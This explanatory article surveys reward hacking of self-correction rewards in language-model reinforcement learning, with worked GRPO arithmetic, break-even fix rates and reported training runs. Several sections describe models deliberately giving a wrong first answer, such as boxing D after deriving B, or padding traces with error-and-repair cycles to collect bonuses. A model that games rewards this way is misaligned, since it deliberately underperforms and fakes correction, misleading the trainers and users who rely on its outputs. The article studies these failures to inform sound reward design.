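# How models game rewards for reflection and self-correction

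## Why models are rewarded for correcting themselves

A language model self-corrects when it finds and repairs a mistake in an answer it has already given or begun. Some developers train for this by giving a model extra reward when it checks, doubts or revises its own work. A model can collect that reward without reasoning any better, for instance by making a mistake in order to fix it, or by writing out checks that would not have caught anything. Researchers call this reward hacking, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of solving the intended task.

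People respond to the same incentive. *AI Mistake Seeding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the writer's cousin Ryan, whose school made pupils draft, proofread and correct their essays on a set schedule. Ryan's first draft had too few errors, so he got a bad grade at the next step. In later essays he added typos and grammar mistakes on purpose to get an A overall. The post uses the story as an analogy for chatbots that might plant mistakes in one message and correct them in the next.

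Ryan knew what he was doing, but a language model need not plan its errors. Training can make errors more common by favouring texts that contain them. A *manufactured error* is an error that training has made more likely because making and then fixing it is rewarded more than being right at once, whether or not the model intends it.

### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its full output on a problem, including reasoning and answers, is called a *trace*. The training algorithm scores several traces, then adjusts the policy to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

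Mathematics and programming suit this method because a simple program can score the answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that has to add up the primes below 20. The model can reason in any way before putting its final answer in a marked box, and a script compares that answer with the correct sum, 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, the script runs the model's function on known inputs and checks the outputs. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right is called an *outcome reward*.

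A score of 1 means little until one knows how often the policy gets the problem right anyway. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a training algorithm that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It has the policy attempt each problem many times and compares the attempts with one another. Each trace receives an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward of this trace − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

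A positive advantage makes the tokens of a trace more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves their likelihood unchanged. Suppose 4 of 16 traces are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right trace has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one trace is right, its advantage rises to +3.87. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives the same warning about any reward that assigns most of a group the same score.

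Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a tiny bonus affects the update about as much as a large one when nothing else separates the traces. If all sixteen traces in a group are right, and the eight that happen to contain some self-checking get an extra 0.01, the mean reward is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005. The eight traces with the bonus then have an advantage of +1 and the other eight −1, exactly as they would if the bonus were 0.5. Working code usually adds a small constant to the divisor (0.0001 in Lambert's sample), but this hardly changes the result here. Lambert also describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division, so a small bonus has only a small effect.

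Training for reward can pull a policy far from the capable general model it started as. The usual restraint is a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the policy's own starting point. A coefficient sets the penalty's strength, and a weak penalty, or none, does little to stop a rewarded habit from spreading. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used only 0.001 for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer measured distance from the original starting point. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) omits the penalty to leave more room for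 exploration.

### Which tokens a reward reinforces

An outcome reward comes once, at the end of a trace that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Working out which of those tokens earned the reward is the problem of *credit assignment*. GRPO avoids the problem by giving every token in a trace the same advantage. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) calls this "a crude approximation" that still works for shorter traces.

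This crude way of assigning credit matters for self-correction. If a trace contains a mistake, then a "wait" and a correct final answer, a positive advantage makes the mistake more likely along with the repair. That alone does not teach a policy to make mistakes, since traces without the mistake earn the same outcome reward and reach the right answer more reliably. An additional reward can change this. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives an example from a task with several rewards, in which a model wrote a query with one wrong column and the training method credited the whole query, including that column. The penalty for an error is spread so thin across the response that credit from other rewards can outweigh it.

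Some methods assign credit more finely. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the coming reward at each point in the trace, which gives each token its own advantage. DeepSeek's researchers also tried a form of GRPO in which a grader scores every reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. The tokens of an early mistake therefore still get credit from the scores of a later correction. Trainers can also choose which tokens to reward. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), a model that fails a task writes a reflection on what might have gone wrong and tries again. If the second try succeeds, only the tokens of the reflection receive reward.

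### Two attempts, or one continuous trace

Researchers study self-correction in two settings. In one, the model makes two attempts with a prompt between them. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a prompt that says the solution above might contain an error and asks the model to correct any error and rewrite the solution. The prompt is the same whether or not the first attempt was wrong, so the model has to judge that for itself. In one problem, the model had to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. Its first attempt reached 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying, got 24, and found the correct remainder, 3.

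The other setting is one continuous trace in which the model backtracks unprompted, often after a word such as "wait". Researchers then have to decide where the first attempt ends. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (Ding, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained its model to write a special marker between one complete response and the next. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had its model alternate between solving and verifying until it judged a solution correct. Ordinary reasoning models don't separate their attempts this clearly, so *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to find every line in which a candidate answer appears. Human raters who checked 100 traces accepted 94% of the candidates it picked out.

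In both settings, the *first attempt* is the answer before any self-correction, and the *final answer* is the answer afterward. Each can be right or wrong, so there are four possible transitions. The table shows the share of each for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, before any training in self-correction. Kumar and colleagues reported the two shares in which correctness changed, and the other two follow from the accuracies they gave.

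| Transition | First attempt | Final answer | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| right-to-right | right | right | 36.8% |
| right-to-wrong | right | wrong | 15.8% |
| wrong-to-right | wrong | right | 4.6% |
| wrong-to-wrong | wrong | wrong | 42.8% |

First-attempt accuracy is the sum of the top two rows, 52.6%. Final accuracy is the sum of right-to-right and wrong-to-right, 41.4%. The *net gain* is final accuracy minus first-attempt accuracy, which equals the wrong-to-right share minus the right-to-wrong share. Here it is −11.2 points. When asked to review its answers, the model changed more than three right answers to wrong ones for each wrong answer it corrected.

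The *fix rate* is the probability that a wrong first attempt is followed by a right final answer. In this example it is 4.6 out of 47.4, or just under 10%. It is useful because the wrong-to-right share can grow either when the model repairs more of its errors or when it makes more errors to repair. But the fix rate also rises when the model makes errors that are easy to repair, and the net gain rises whenever first attempts get worse while final answers stay the same.

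### Where the score comes from

An answer checker, like Lambert's script, compares an answer with a known solution or runs it against tests. It does not grade the reasoning that led to the answer. A *process reward model* is a learned grader that scores the reasoning step by step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) presents it as a response to graders of final answers, which give a long trace only a single coarse signal. A *judge model* is a general language model that assesses a text on instruction. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes such judges, which are not trained for the task, from reward models built for it.

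Learned graders can score things that a checker cannot, but a policy can also learn to get high scores from them without doing the task well. DeepSeek's researchers did not use them for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because they had seen reward hacking of such graders in large-scale training. Every step can sometimes be scored without a learned grader. Ma and colleagues used the answer key to give each solution in a trace +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, and each verification +1 if its verdict was correct and −1 if it was not.

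### Why outcome reward seems not to be enough

A *reflection reward* is any extra reward for checking, doubting, revising or repairing one's own work, such as a reward for accurate verification. Designers add one because useful self-correction often stays rare when only the outcome is rewarded. When Ding and colleagues appended "Wait" to the responses of a reasoning model that was right 79.8% of the time, only 0.3% of the samples went from wrong to right, or roughly 1.5% of the wrong first attempts. Reinforcement learning with a prompt that encouraged self-correction still left the wrong-to-right share below 1%. They also trained a model to write two responses and rewarded it only for the correctness of the second, but the accuracy of the two stayed nearly identical throughout. Kumar and colleagues found the same tendency with separate attempts and named it behaviour collapse, in which the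 model learns to give its best answer first and then more or less repeat it.

An outcome reward gives a model no specific incentive to correct itself, because a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model reaches it immediately or after fixing a mistake. If the model rarely corrects itself, training also has few corrections to reinforce.

Models can learn to write reflective text without a bonus for it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded only for correct answers and the required format. During training, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its traces grew longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. However, Kang and colleagues examined eight reasoning models, including a later version of DeepSeek-R1, and found that over 90% of reflections merely confirmed the model's existing answer. Usually, less than 2% changed a wrong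 answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and added between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. Their method misses errors that a model corrects before its first candidate answer, so rewarding correct answers may teach more self-correction than these figures suggest.

Designers who want more than this have to choose what else to reward. Kumar and colleagues added a bonus for progress from the first attempt to the second. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) rewards the quality of the reflection itself, judged by five ranked principles. The most basic is truthfulness, which means that a reflection should not invent errors in correct steps or approve incorrect ones. The second is that it should propose a valid correction or a specific next step, with a penalty for merely complaining.

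## When a deliberate error earns more than a correct answer

Once a designer rewards correction as well as correctness, the four transitions can earn different amounts, and a model may do better by being wrong first. Consider these payoffs:

| Transition | Payoff |
|---|---|
| wrong-to-right | 1.0 |
| right-to-right | 0.75 |
| wrong-to-wrong | 0 |
| right-to-wrong | −0.25 |

These rewards look sensible, but they let a model earn more by deliberately getting its first attempt wrong and then correcting it than by answering correctly from the start. A correction earns the most because corrections are rare, and changing a right answer to a wrong one is penalized. Any trace that ends right earns more than any trace that ends wrong, so a model cannot gain from a wrong final answer.

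### The break-even fix rate

Suppose the model is able to solve a problem. It can give the right answer at once and keep it, which earns the right-to-right payoff. Or it can give a wrong answer and then try to repair it, which succeeds with a probability equal to the fix rate, *f*. Failing first earns more on average when

*f* × (wrong-to-right payoff) + (1 − *f*) × (wrong-to-wrong payoff) > right-to-right payoff

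With the payoffs above, this becomes *f* × 1.0 + (1 − *f*) × 0 > 0.75, so failing first wins when the fix rate is above 0.75. In general:

break-even fix rate = (right-to-right − wrong-to-wrong) / (wrong-to-right − wrong-to-wrong)

A plain outcome reward gives 1 to both transitions that end right, so its break-even fix rate is exactly 1. A deliberate mistake can never earn more than a correct first answer, and it earns as much only if the model is certain to repair it. Any extra reward for repair lowers the break-even rate. With a bonus of 0.01 for wrong-to-right, it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A penalty for failed repairs raises the rate, but never back to 1. If wrong-to-wrong earned −1 instead of 0 in the table, the break-even fix rate would be 1.75/2, or 0.875, and a model that could always repair its mistakes would still gain by making them.

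The calculation assumes that the model keeps its right first answers. Changing one to a wrong answer lowers the reward by a full point, from 0.75 to −0.25. If the model does this to a share *h* of its right first answers, they earn 0.75 − *h* on average, which is also the new break-even fix rate. In the figures from Kumar and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed 30% of its right first answers to wrong ones (15.8 of every 52.6), so its break-even fix rate would be 0.45.

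### Why manufactured errors are easy to fix

Measured fix rates are far below both thresholds. The rate was just under 10% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and roughly 1.5% for the model that Ding and colleagues prompted with "Wait". At those rates, failing first would earn 0.10 or less, compared with 0.75 for answering correctly the first time.

But those rates come from problems that the models got wrong while trying to get them right. A model usually finds such problems hard or has misunderstood them, and a second look draws on the same faulty knowledge. A deliberate error, though, can be made on a problem that the model is able to solve. In Lambert's example of adding up the primes below 20, a model could work out the correct sum, 77, in its reasoning, then put 75 in the first answer box and 77 in the second. The correction takes a few tokens and no new arithmetic, so the fix rate is close to 1.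 A model that Ding and colleagues trained with the rewards above learned to do much the same thing.

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) suggests that correcting an error depends heavily on having the right answer at hand. In its experiment, two models answered 327 questions, saw a challenger's answer and argument, and then answered again. When the model was wrong and the challenger right, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 84.1% of the time and Gemma-2 9B 93.2%. Both rates are above 0.75. They are high partly because the models readily adopted whatever the challenger proposed, since the same models kept a right answer against a wrong challenger only 53.3% and 25.1% of the time. A model that makes a deliberate error doesn't have to judge whether a proposed answer is right, because it switches to the one it has already worked out.

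A deliberate error can earn more even when the model's serious answer might be wrong. Suppose one serious attempt succeeds with probability *p*. A model that writes a junk answer first and makes its serious attempt second earns *p* on average. A model that makes its serious attempt first and then fixes a share *f* of its mistakes earns 0.75*p* + *f*(1 − *p*). With Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy and fix rate, the junk-first strategy earns 0.53 and the honest one earns 0.44, even if the honest model never spoils a right answer. At a fix rate of 10%, honest revision earns more only on problems that the model solves less than about 29% of the time.

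### How training reaches the exploit without a plan

A policy does not have to work any of this out. Suppose it makes four attempts at a problem, and all four end with the right answer. One trace contains a slip and a repair and earns 1. The other three are right at once and earn 0.75 each. The mean is 0.8125 and the standard deviation about 0.108, so GRPO assigns these advantages:

| Trace | Reward | Advantage |
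|---|---|---|
| slips, then repairs | 1.0 | +1.73 |
| right at once | 0.75 | −0.58 |
| right at once | 0.75 | −0.58 |
| right at once | 0.75 | −0.58 |

An outcome reward would have given all four traces an advantage of zero. With this reward, the update makes the deliberate error more likely and an immediate correct answer less likely.

The exact advantages depend on the implementation. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of traces and would give +1.5 and −0.5. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be about +0.19 and −0.06. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the handling of this standard deviation as the main difference between the three algorithms. Changing it alters the size of the advantages, but the trace with the deliberate error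 still has a positive advantage and the traces that are immediately correct still have a negative one.

The training signal changes when some traces end wrong. If one of the three immediately correct traces instead never reaches the right answer, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0, and the advantages become +1, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. Training now encourages answering correctly at once, but only a third as strongly as making an error and then correcting it. The size of the bonus also affects the advantages, which it does not when every trace ends right. The harm is therefore greatest on problems that the policy already solves every time, and those usually become more common as training goes on.

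The first slip need not be deliberate. Even if only 0.3% of traces go from wrong to right, as with the "Wait" prompt, about one group of sixteen in 21 contains such a repair, so a batch of a thousand problems would supply nearly fifty such groups. Training then makes a real misunderstanding with a fix rate of 0.10 rarer, because it earns only 0.10 on average, and makes a slip with a fix rate of 0.95 more common, because it earns 0.95, more than the 0.75 for being right.

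The habit also reinforces itself. When two of the four traces make a deliberate error and correct it, those two have an advantage of +1 and the other two have −1. When three do, the one remaining immediate right answer has an advantage of −1.73. When all four do, every advantage is zero, so the reward no longer encourages the habit but doesn't reverse it either.

### Errors and repairs priced step by step

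A reward that compares only the first and final answers can pay for one manufactured error per trace. A grader that scores every step can pay for many. Suppose that making an error costs *a*, noticing it earns *d*, and repairing it earns *b*, where *b* counts only what the repair earns beyond the normal reward for a correct step. One cycle of error, notice and repair then changes the total reward by

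*d* + *b* − *a*

If *d* + *b* is greater than *a*, each cycle increases the total reward, and the model can repeat the cycle until it reaches its length limit.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) provides a realistic value for *a*. Its judge model labels each step of a trace that reached the right answer, and a step with invalid reasoning carries a penalty weight of 0.40. Suppose another designer kept this penalty but added rewards of 0.25 for noticing an error and 0.25 for repairing it. Each cycle of making, noticing and repairing an error would then earn a net 0.10. Ten cycles would earn 1.0, as much as a typical outcome reward for solving the whole problem.

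The incentive to make a deliberate error can be hard to see in a scheme that looks balanced. Ma and colleagues scored solutions and verifications +1 or −1. If these scores are simply added, a trace with a right solution and a correct verification gets 2. A trace that starts with a wrong solution, correctly rejects it, and then gives a right solution and a correct verification also gets 2, because the +1 for spotting the error cancels the −1 for making it. Even the smallest additional bonus for repair would make the trace with the error score higher.

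This problem appeared in reinforcement learning long before language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance and to reach a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward each time it headed toward the goal.

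Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example in which every step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step toward the goal. A step toward the goal now earns 2 points and a step away loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 point each time. With no limit on the number of steps, this eventually earns more than reaching the goal. Moving away from the goal corresponds to making an error, and moving back corresponds to repairing it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such loops to bonuses that don't equal the change in some function of the agent's situation. Safeguards for self-correction apply the same remedy, which is to use bonuses that do.

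Designers end up rewarding deliberate errors more than correct answers because it is hard to foresee how small rewards add up. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of a racing agent that loops through checkpoints to collect points and never finishes the race.

A model that repeatedly makes and repairs errors for reward will eventually reach a length limit, but summed step rewards can distort its reasoning long before then. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained on a process reward model's scores could reach very high totals by repeating unnecessary steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), the grader scored steps of general thinking well above other steps, and summing the scores led to more thinking and fewer attempts to solve the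 problem. Neither experiment rewarded repairs, so they are evidence of repetition for reward but not of deliberate errors.

### The three conditions

Making a deliberate error and then correcting it works as an exploit only when a corrected error gets more reward than a correct first answer, training applies that reward to the tokens that made the error, and the error is easy to correct.

**Correcting a wrong answer can earn more than being right the first time.** Whether it does can depend on a small change in the reward. *SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) trained models that answer questions about images to write a solution, a reflection and a second solution. The reflection earned 0.5 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.25 for keeping a right one, nothing for failing to correct a wrong one, and −0.25 for spoiling a right one. A correct first solution earned another 0.5. Ding and colleagues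 cite this work as the source of the rewards they tested, but their rewards match what results from giving that 0.5 to the final answer instead, so that correcting a wrong answer earns 1 and keeping a right one earns 0.75.

| Transition | 0.5 for a right first answer | 0.5 for a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| wrong-to-right | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| right-to-right | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| wrong-to-wrong | 0 | 0 |
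| right-to-wrong | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Break-even fix rate | 1.5 (impossible) | 0.75 |

When the first answer earns the 0.5, a model earns less by making a mistake and fixing it than by answering correctly at once, even if it is certain to fix the mistake. The bonus for useful reflection still seems to help, since the average score of Wan and colleagues' smaller model on five benchmarks fell from 53.5 to 52.0 without it.

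Under the reward that Abbasloo and Cheng use in training, a deliberate first error can match a correct answer but not beat it. Their model answers, argues against its own answer, judges that argument, and answers again. A correct first answer earns 1, a correct judgment 0.4, and a correct final answer 1, or 2 if both the first answer and the argument's answer were wrong. A model that is right throughout earns 2.4. A model that starts wrong earns at most 2.4 if it ends right and at most 0.4 if it ends wrong, so the break-even fix rate is 1. Without the reward for a correct first answer, being right throughout would earn only 1.4, and the break-even fix rate would fall to 0.5.

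**The reward reaches the tokens that made the error.** With GRPO it always does, because all tokens in a trace share one advantage. It also does when steps are graded individually, if each step is credited with the rewards of later steps, as in *VeriGate* (2026). With the reward values above, the tokens of a manufactured error would then receive −0.40 for the error, +0.25 for noticing it and +0.25 for repairing it, a net gain of 0.10. If each step received only its own reward, the error's tokens would get −0.40 and the policy would learn to avoid them. It would still be rewarded for appearing to notice errors, whether or not there were any.

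**The error is easy to undo.** A wrong number in an answer box affects nothing else, so replacing it is enough. A wrong value near the start of a derivation can spread through many later lines, and the model may make new mistakes while redoing them. If it redoes each line correctly 95% of the time, its chance of repairing five lines is 77%, just above the break-even rate of 75%. For six lines the chance is 74%, so the deliberate error earns less on average than a correct answer. Training with these rewards should therefore favour errors close to the stated answer, such as a wrong option letter after sound reasoning, over mistakes in the reasoning.

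## Training runs in which models answered wrongly first

Ding and colleagues saw manufactured errors while testing ways to teach self-correction to Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model that processes text and images. They trained it once with an outcome reward and once with the rewards from the previous section, so comparing the two runs shows what rewarding correction added.

### A right derivation and a wrong letter

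Ding and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to write two complete responses with a marker between them. In each of the 10,000 training examples, the first response came from the model itself and the second from a larger model that had seen the correct answer. For 6,000 of the questions, the model had given both right and wrong answers when sampled, so many examples may have shown a wrong answer followed by a right one.

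Reinforcement learning then used ViRL-39k, a set of about 39,000 questions with images, and Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). GSPO computes advantages within a group as GRPO does, but it limits the size of updates per trace instead of per token. A wrong first answer therefore still shares the credit for a later correction. The GSPO objective Ding and colleagues give has no KL penalty.

The run with the outcome reward is a useful control. Its two responses were almost equally accurate from the earliest steps onward, so the fine-tuning examples had not already taught the model to answer wrongly first.

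With the other reward, hacking appeared after about 200 training steps. Training became unstable, and the model's reasoning eventually got worse overall. That decline doesn't follow from the reward alone, since a model exploiting it should still finish with the right answer. Ding and colleagues attribute the decline to the hacking but don't explain how the hacking caused it. Rewarding a wrong letter after a sound derivation may weaken the link between reasoning and answer, which the second response also needs.

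The paper includes one hacked trace, from a multiple-choice geometry question. The lengths of AB and AC are in the ratio 2:5, AC is 25, and the model has to find AB. The model worked out that each part was 5 and AB was therefore 10, checked that 10:25 reduces to 2:5, and wrote that the correct answer was (B) 10. Then it put D in the answer box. After the marker, it called the lengths 2*x* and 5*x*, solved for *x* = 5, got 10 again and boxed B. The trace earned a reward of 1, while boxing B both times would have earned 0.75.

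The check in the first response was sound, and the only error was the letter given after it, D, which contradicted the check. The second response never mentions D or explains what was wrong with it. In an ordinary mistake by the model that Ding and colleagues eventually released, by contrast, the wrong answer followed from the reasoning. Asked how many years in a chart had a value above 4%, the model read 4.1% for 2010, marked that as not above 4, and answered five instead of six. It made the same mistake when it recounted.

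Ding and colleagues write that the model gave the wrong answer deliberately. The trace shows only that the model derived the right answer and then boxed a different one. It contains no remark about rewards or about planning to correct the answer later. A single trace is also not enough to establish how common the behaviour was, since models occasionally write the wrong letter by accident. The training curves make an accident unlikely, but Ding and colleagues do not count how many wrong first answers followed a correct derivation.

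### The original reward favours being right first

Ding and colleagues tested a modified version of the rewards in SRPO, a method from Wan and colleagues. SRPO gives 0.5 for a correct first answer rather than a correct final one. It also gives 0.5 for putting the reasoning in the required format, 0.25 for marking off the reflection correctly, and up to 0.1 for length, with the maximum when the whole response is twice as long as the first solution.

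With perfect format and length, a model earns 1.60 in total for keeping a right answer and 1.35 for correcting a wrong one. The length bonus is too small to reverse that order, so the original reward gives models no reason to answer wrongly first. Oddly, a model that changes a right answer to a wrong one earns 1.10, more than the 0.85 it would earn for being wrong throughout.

Wan and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and reported no manufactured errors. Ding and colleagues also ran SRPO as a baseline on their own 8-billion-parameter model. Training did not collapse, and the model's average on seven benchmarks rose from 62.2 to 67.4 with eight traces per question and 68.3 with sixteen, slightly below plain GRPO's 68.0 and 69.1. This result is hard to interpret because Ding and colleagues say that they followed the original training settings but also present the altered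 payoffs as the original ones. If the baseline used the true SRPO reward, its stability is expected from the reward totals. If it used the altered payoffs, the model had an incentive to answer wrongly first, but the damage did not occur.

### Reversing the order of the payoffs

A cleaner test changes only which transition earns more reward. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss*, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another open vision-language model. The model answered a question, then received a prompt saying that the solution might contain an error and asking it to evaluate the solution and give a final answer.

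When correcting a wrong answer earned more than keeping a right one, the accuracy of first answers on held-out questions collapsed. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to answer wrongly on purpose to get the larger reward. When keeping a right answer earned more, first-answer accuracy did not collapse, but the model hardly improved between its first and final answers. The two runs link the collapse to which behavior earned more, and they extend the finding from one continuous trace to two separate attempts.

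Wang and colleagues don't state the size of the rewards in these runs or print a trace in which the model knew the right answer and withheld it. Their evidence is the fall in accuracy, which can have other causes. When they reran Kumar and colleagues' method, for example, the trained model's first answers were less accurate than the untrained model's on seven of eight benchmarks, but the scores alone don't show why.

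The proposed remedy, AdaPO, gives a larger reward for correction on questions where the policy's first answers are mostly wrong, and for keeping right answers on questions where its first answers are mostly right. It also strengthens the KL penalty on the first answer whenever the reward for correction is larger, to keep the policy from learning to make errors in that answer.

### Mathematics without a bonus for correction

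A model can learn to answer wrongly first even when correcting a mistake earns no bonus. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained text models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics. The model answers a problem, judges whether its answer is right, and tries again only if it judged the answer wrong. Normally, each correct attempt earns a reward of 1, as does each accurate judgment.

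In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues stopped rewarding the first attempt directly and instead credited it with the reward for the verdict that followed. The model began to give arbitrary first answers, correctly judge them wrong to earn that reward, and then answer properly.

The incentive to answer correctly the first time had become weak. A first answer with an accurate verdict earned a reward of 1 whether the answer was right or wrong, and a successful second attempt after a wrong answer brought the total to 2. By the formula in the previous section, the break-even fix rate is zero, so a model that fails first loses no reward even if it never corrects the answer. An arbitrary answer may also be easier to judge than a serious one, which makes the reward for an accurate verdict more certain.

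This experiment addresses a doubt about the two vision-language cases. If a model's first answers get worse while training is collapsing, the cause may be general damage to the model. In this experiment, the final answers kept improving normally while the first ones became arbitrary, so the model had not lost the ability to solve the problems.

Jiang and colleagues say that the model's recall of wrong answers fell to zero, but a model that labels almost every answer wrong would catch nearly all its wrong answers. They probably meant recall of right answers, because the rest of their account is consistent.

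### Database queries and agents

In *Progress-SQL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The model had up to four tries. After each failed try, the training program compared the model's query with the correct one and gave the model feedback naming the faulty parts.

A correct query earned a reward that halved with each extra try. A second reward was given for improvement between the first and last queries, with a penalty for no improvement. As written, the formula penalizes a correct first query, because the session ends there and no improvement is possible. The halving compensated for this, and Zhang and colleagues chose the weights so that early success generally earned the most reward.

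They then removed the halving. The model took more tries, its total reward kept rising, and its first queries got worse. The table shows the model's accuracy, based on the majority vote of eight samples, when it had to answer in one try without feedback. BIRD and Spider are standard sets of database questions.

| Model | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 52.3% | 79.7% |
| trained with halving | 64.3% | 87.1% |
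| trained without halving | 47.5% | 61.3% |

Training without the halving left the model worse at first attempts than it had been with no training. Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to reliance on the feedback. A rough first query brought hints drawn from the correct answer, so the model gained information as well as reward by failing. It may simply have stopped trying hard on the first attempt. Nothing suggests that it had worked out the right query and held it back, as the geometry model did with B.

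Other work on repeated attempts is weaker evidence still. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training over several tries made models worse when they had only one try, and that the decline was smaller when later answers earned less reward. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared individual actions by a trained agent and its base model. The trained agent did better after errors, but early in a task it had little advantage and sometimes did worse. Its overall gains shrank or reversed when it had few steps. A reward for eventual success gives models little incentive to get early steps right, which would explain both results even if making errors earned no extra reward.

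For code, the clearest warning comes from *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), which says that a model rewarded only for the difference between its attempts may intentionally make the first one worse. The paper uses a different reward for that reason, but does not report seeing this happen.

### Runs in which the behaviour did not appear

The conditions in the previous section also predict when training should *not* produce manufactured errors, and several runs fit.

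Kumar and colleagues tried adding a bonus to the second attempt's reward, equal to its improvement over the first, and passing 80% of the total back to the first attempt. The model still collapsed into repeating its first answer. The size of the rewards may explain why it did not start making mistakes instead. If a correct first attempt earns 1 by itself, two correct attempts give the first a total of 1 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8. A wrong attempt followed by a correct one gives the first 0.8 × (1 + 1), or 1.6, so answering wrongly first earns less even if the model is certain to correct itself.

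In Abbasloo and Cheng's runs on models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, first answers did not become less accurate, which fits a reward whose break-even fix rate is 1. They also found that training for final accuracy alone made a model increasingly likely to abandon a right answer and then recover it. An outcome reward does not discourage this, so a rise in corrected errors does not prove that a bonus caused the rise. Showing that requires a comparison run without the bonus, which Ding and colleagues had.

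The complete method of Jiang and colleagues gave a different kind of null result, because its rewards would favour failing first if summed over the whole trace. Being right at once earns 2, while a wrong answer followed by an accurate verdict and a successful repair earns 3, including a bonus of 1 for improvement. But the method trains each turn only on that turn's reward, so the first answer gets no credit for the repair. The smallest model's first-answer accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 53.2% to 62.2%. Raising the bonus to 5 or 10 brought no further gain, and Jiang and colleagues mention no collapse at those settings.

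The table sets the break-even fix rate of each run, calculated from its reward where possible, against what happened to the first answers.

| Training run | Break-even fix rate | Later reward reaches first answer? | First answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, first answer unpaid | 0 | yes | became arbitrary |
| Ding and colleagues, altered payoffs | 0.75 | yes | contradicted the model's own reasoning |
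| Wang and colleagues, correction earns more | below 1 | yes | accuracy collapsed |
| Zhang and colleagues, no halving | below 1 | yes | worse than before training |
| Ding and colleagues, outcome reward | 1 | yes | as accurate as second answers |
| Abbasloo and Cheng | 1 | yes | no less accurate |
| Kumar and colleagues, reward passed back | 1.125 | 80% of it | repeated on the second attempt |
| Jiang and colleagues, complete method | 0.5 | no | more accurate |

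The pattern matches the theory, but the runs differ in model, task and algorithm. A single well-documented exception would complicate the pattern, and the SRPO baseline that Ding and colleagues ran could be one.

### How much the observations can support

Ding and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues have independently reported models that answered wrongly first when the reward favoured it. The database experiment is closely related. Together they cover images, mathematics and code, and include both corrections within one continuous trace and corrections across separate attempts. The runs used PPO, GRPO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO. The models were less varied. All had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most belong to the Qwen family.

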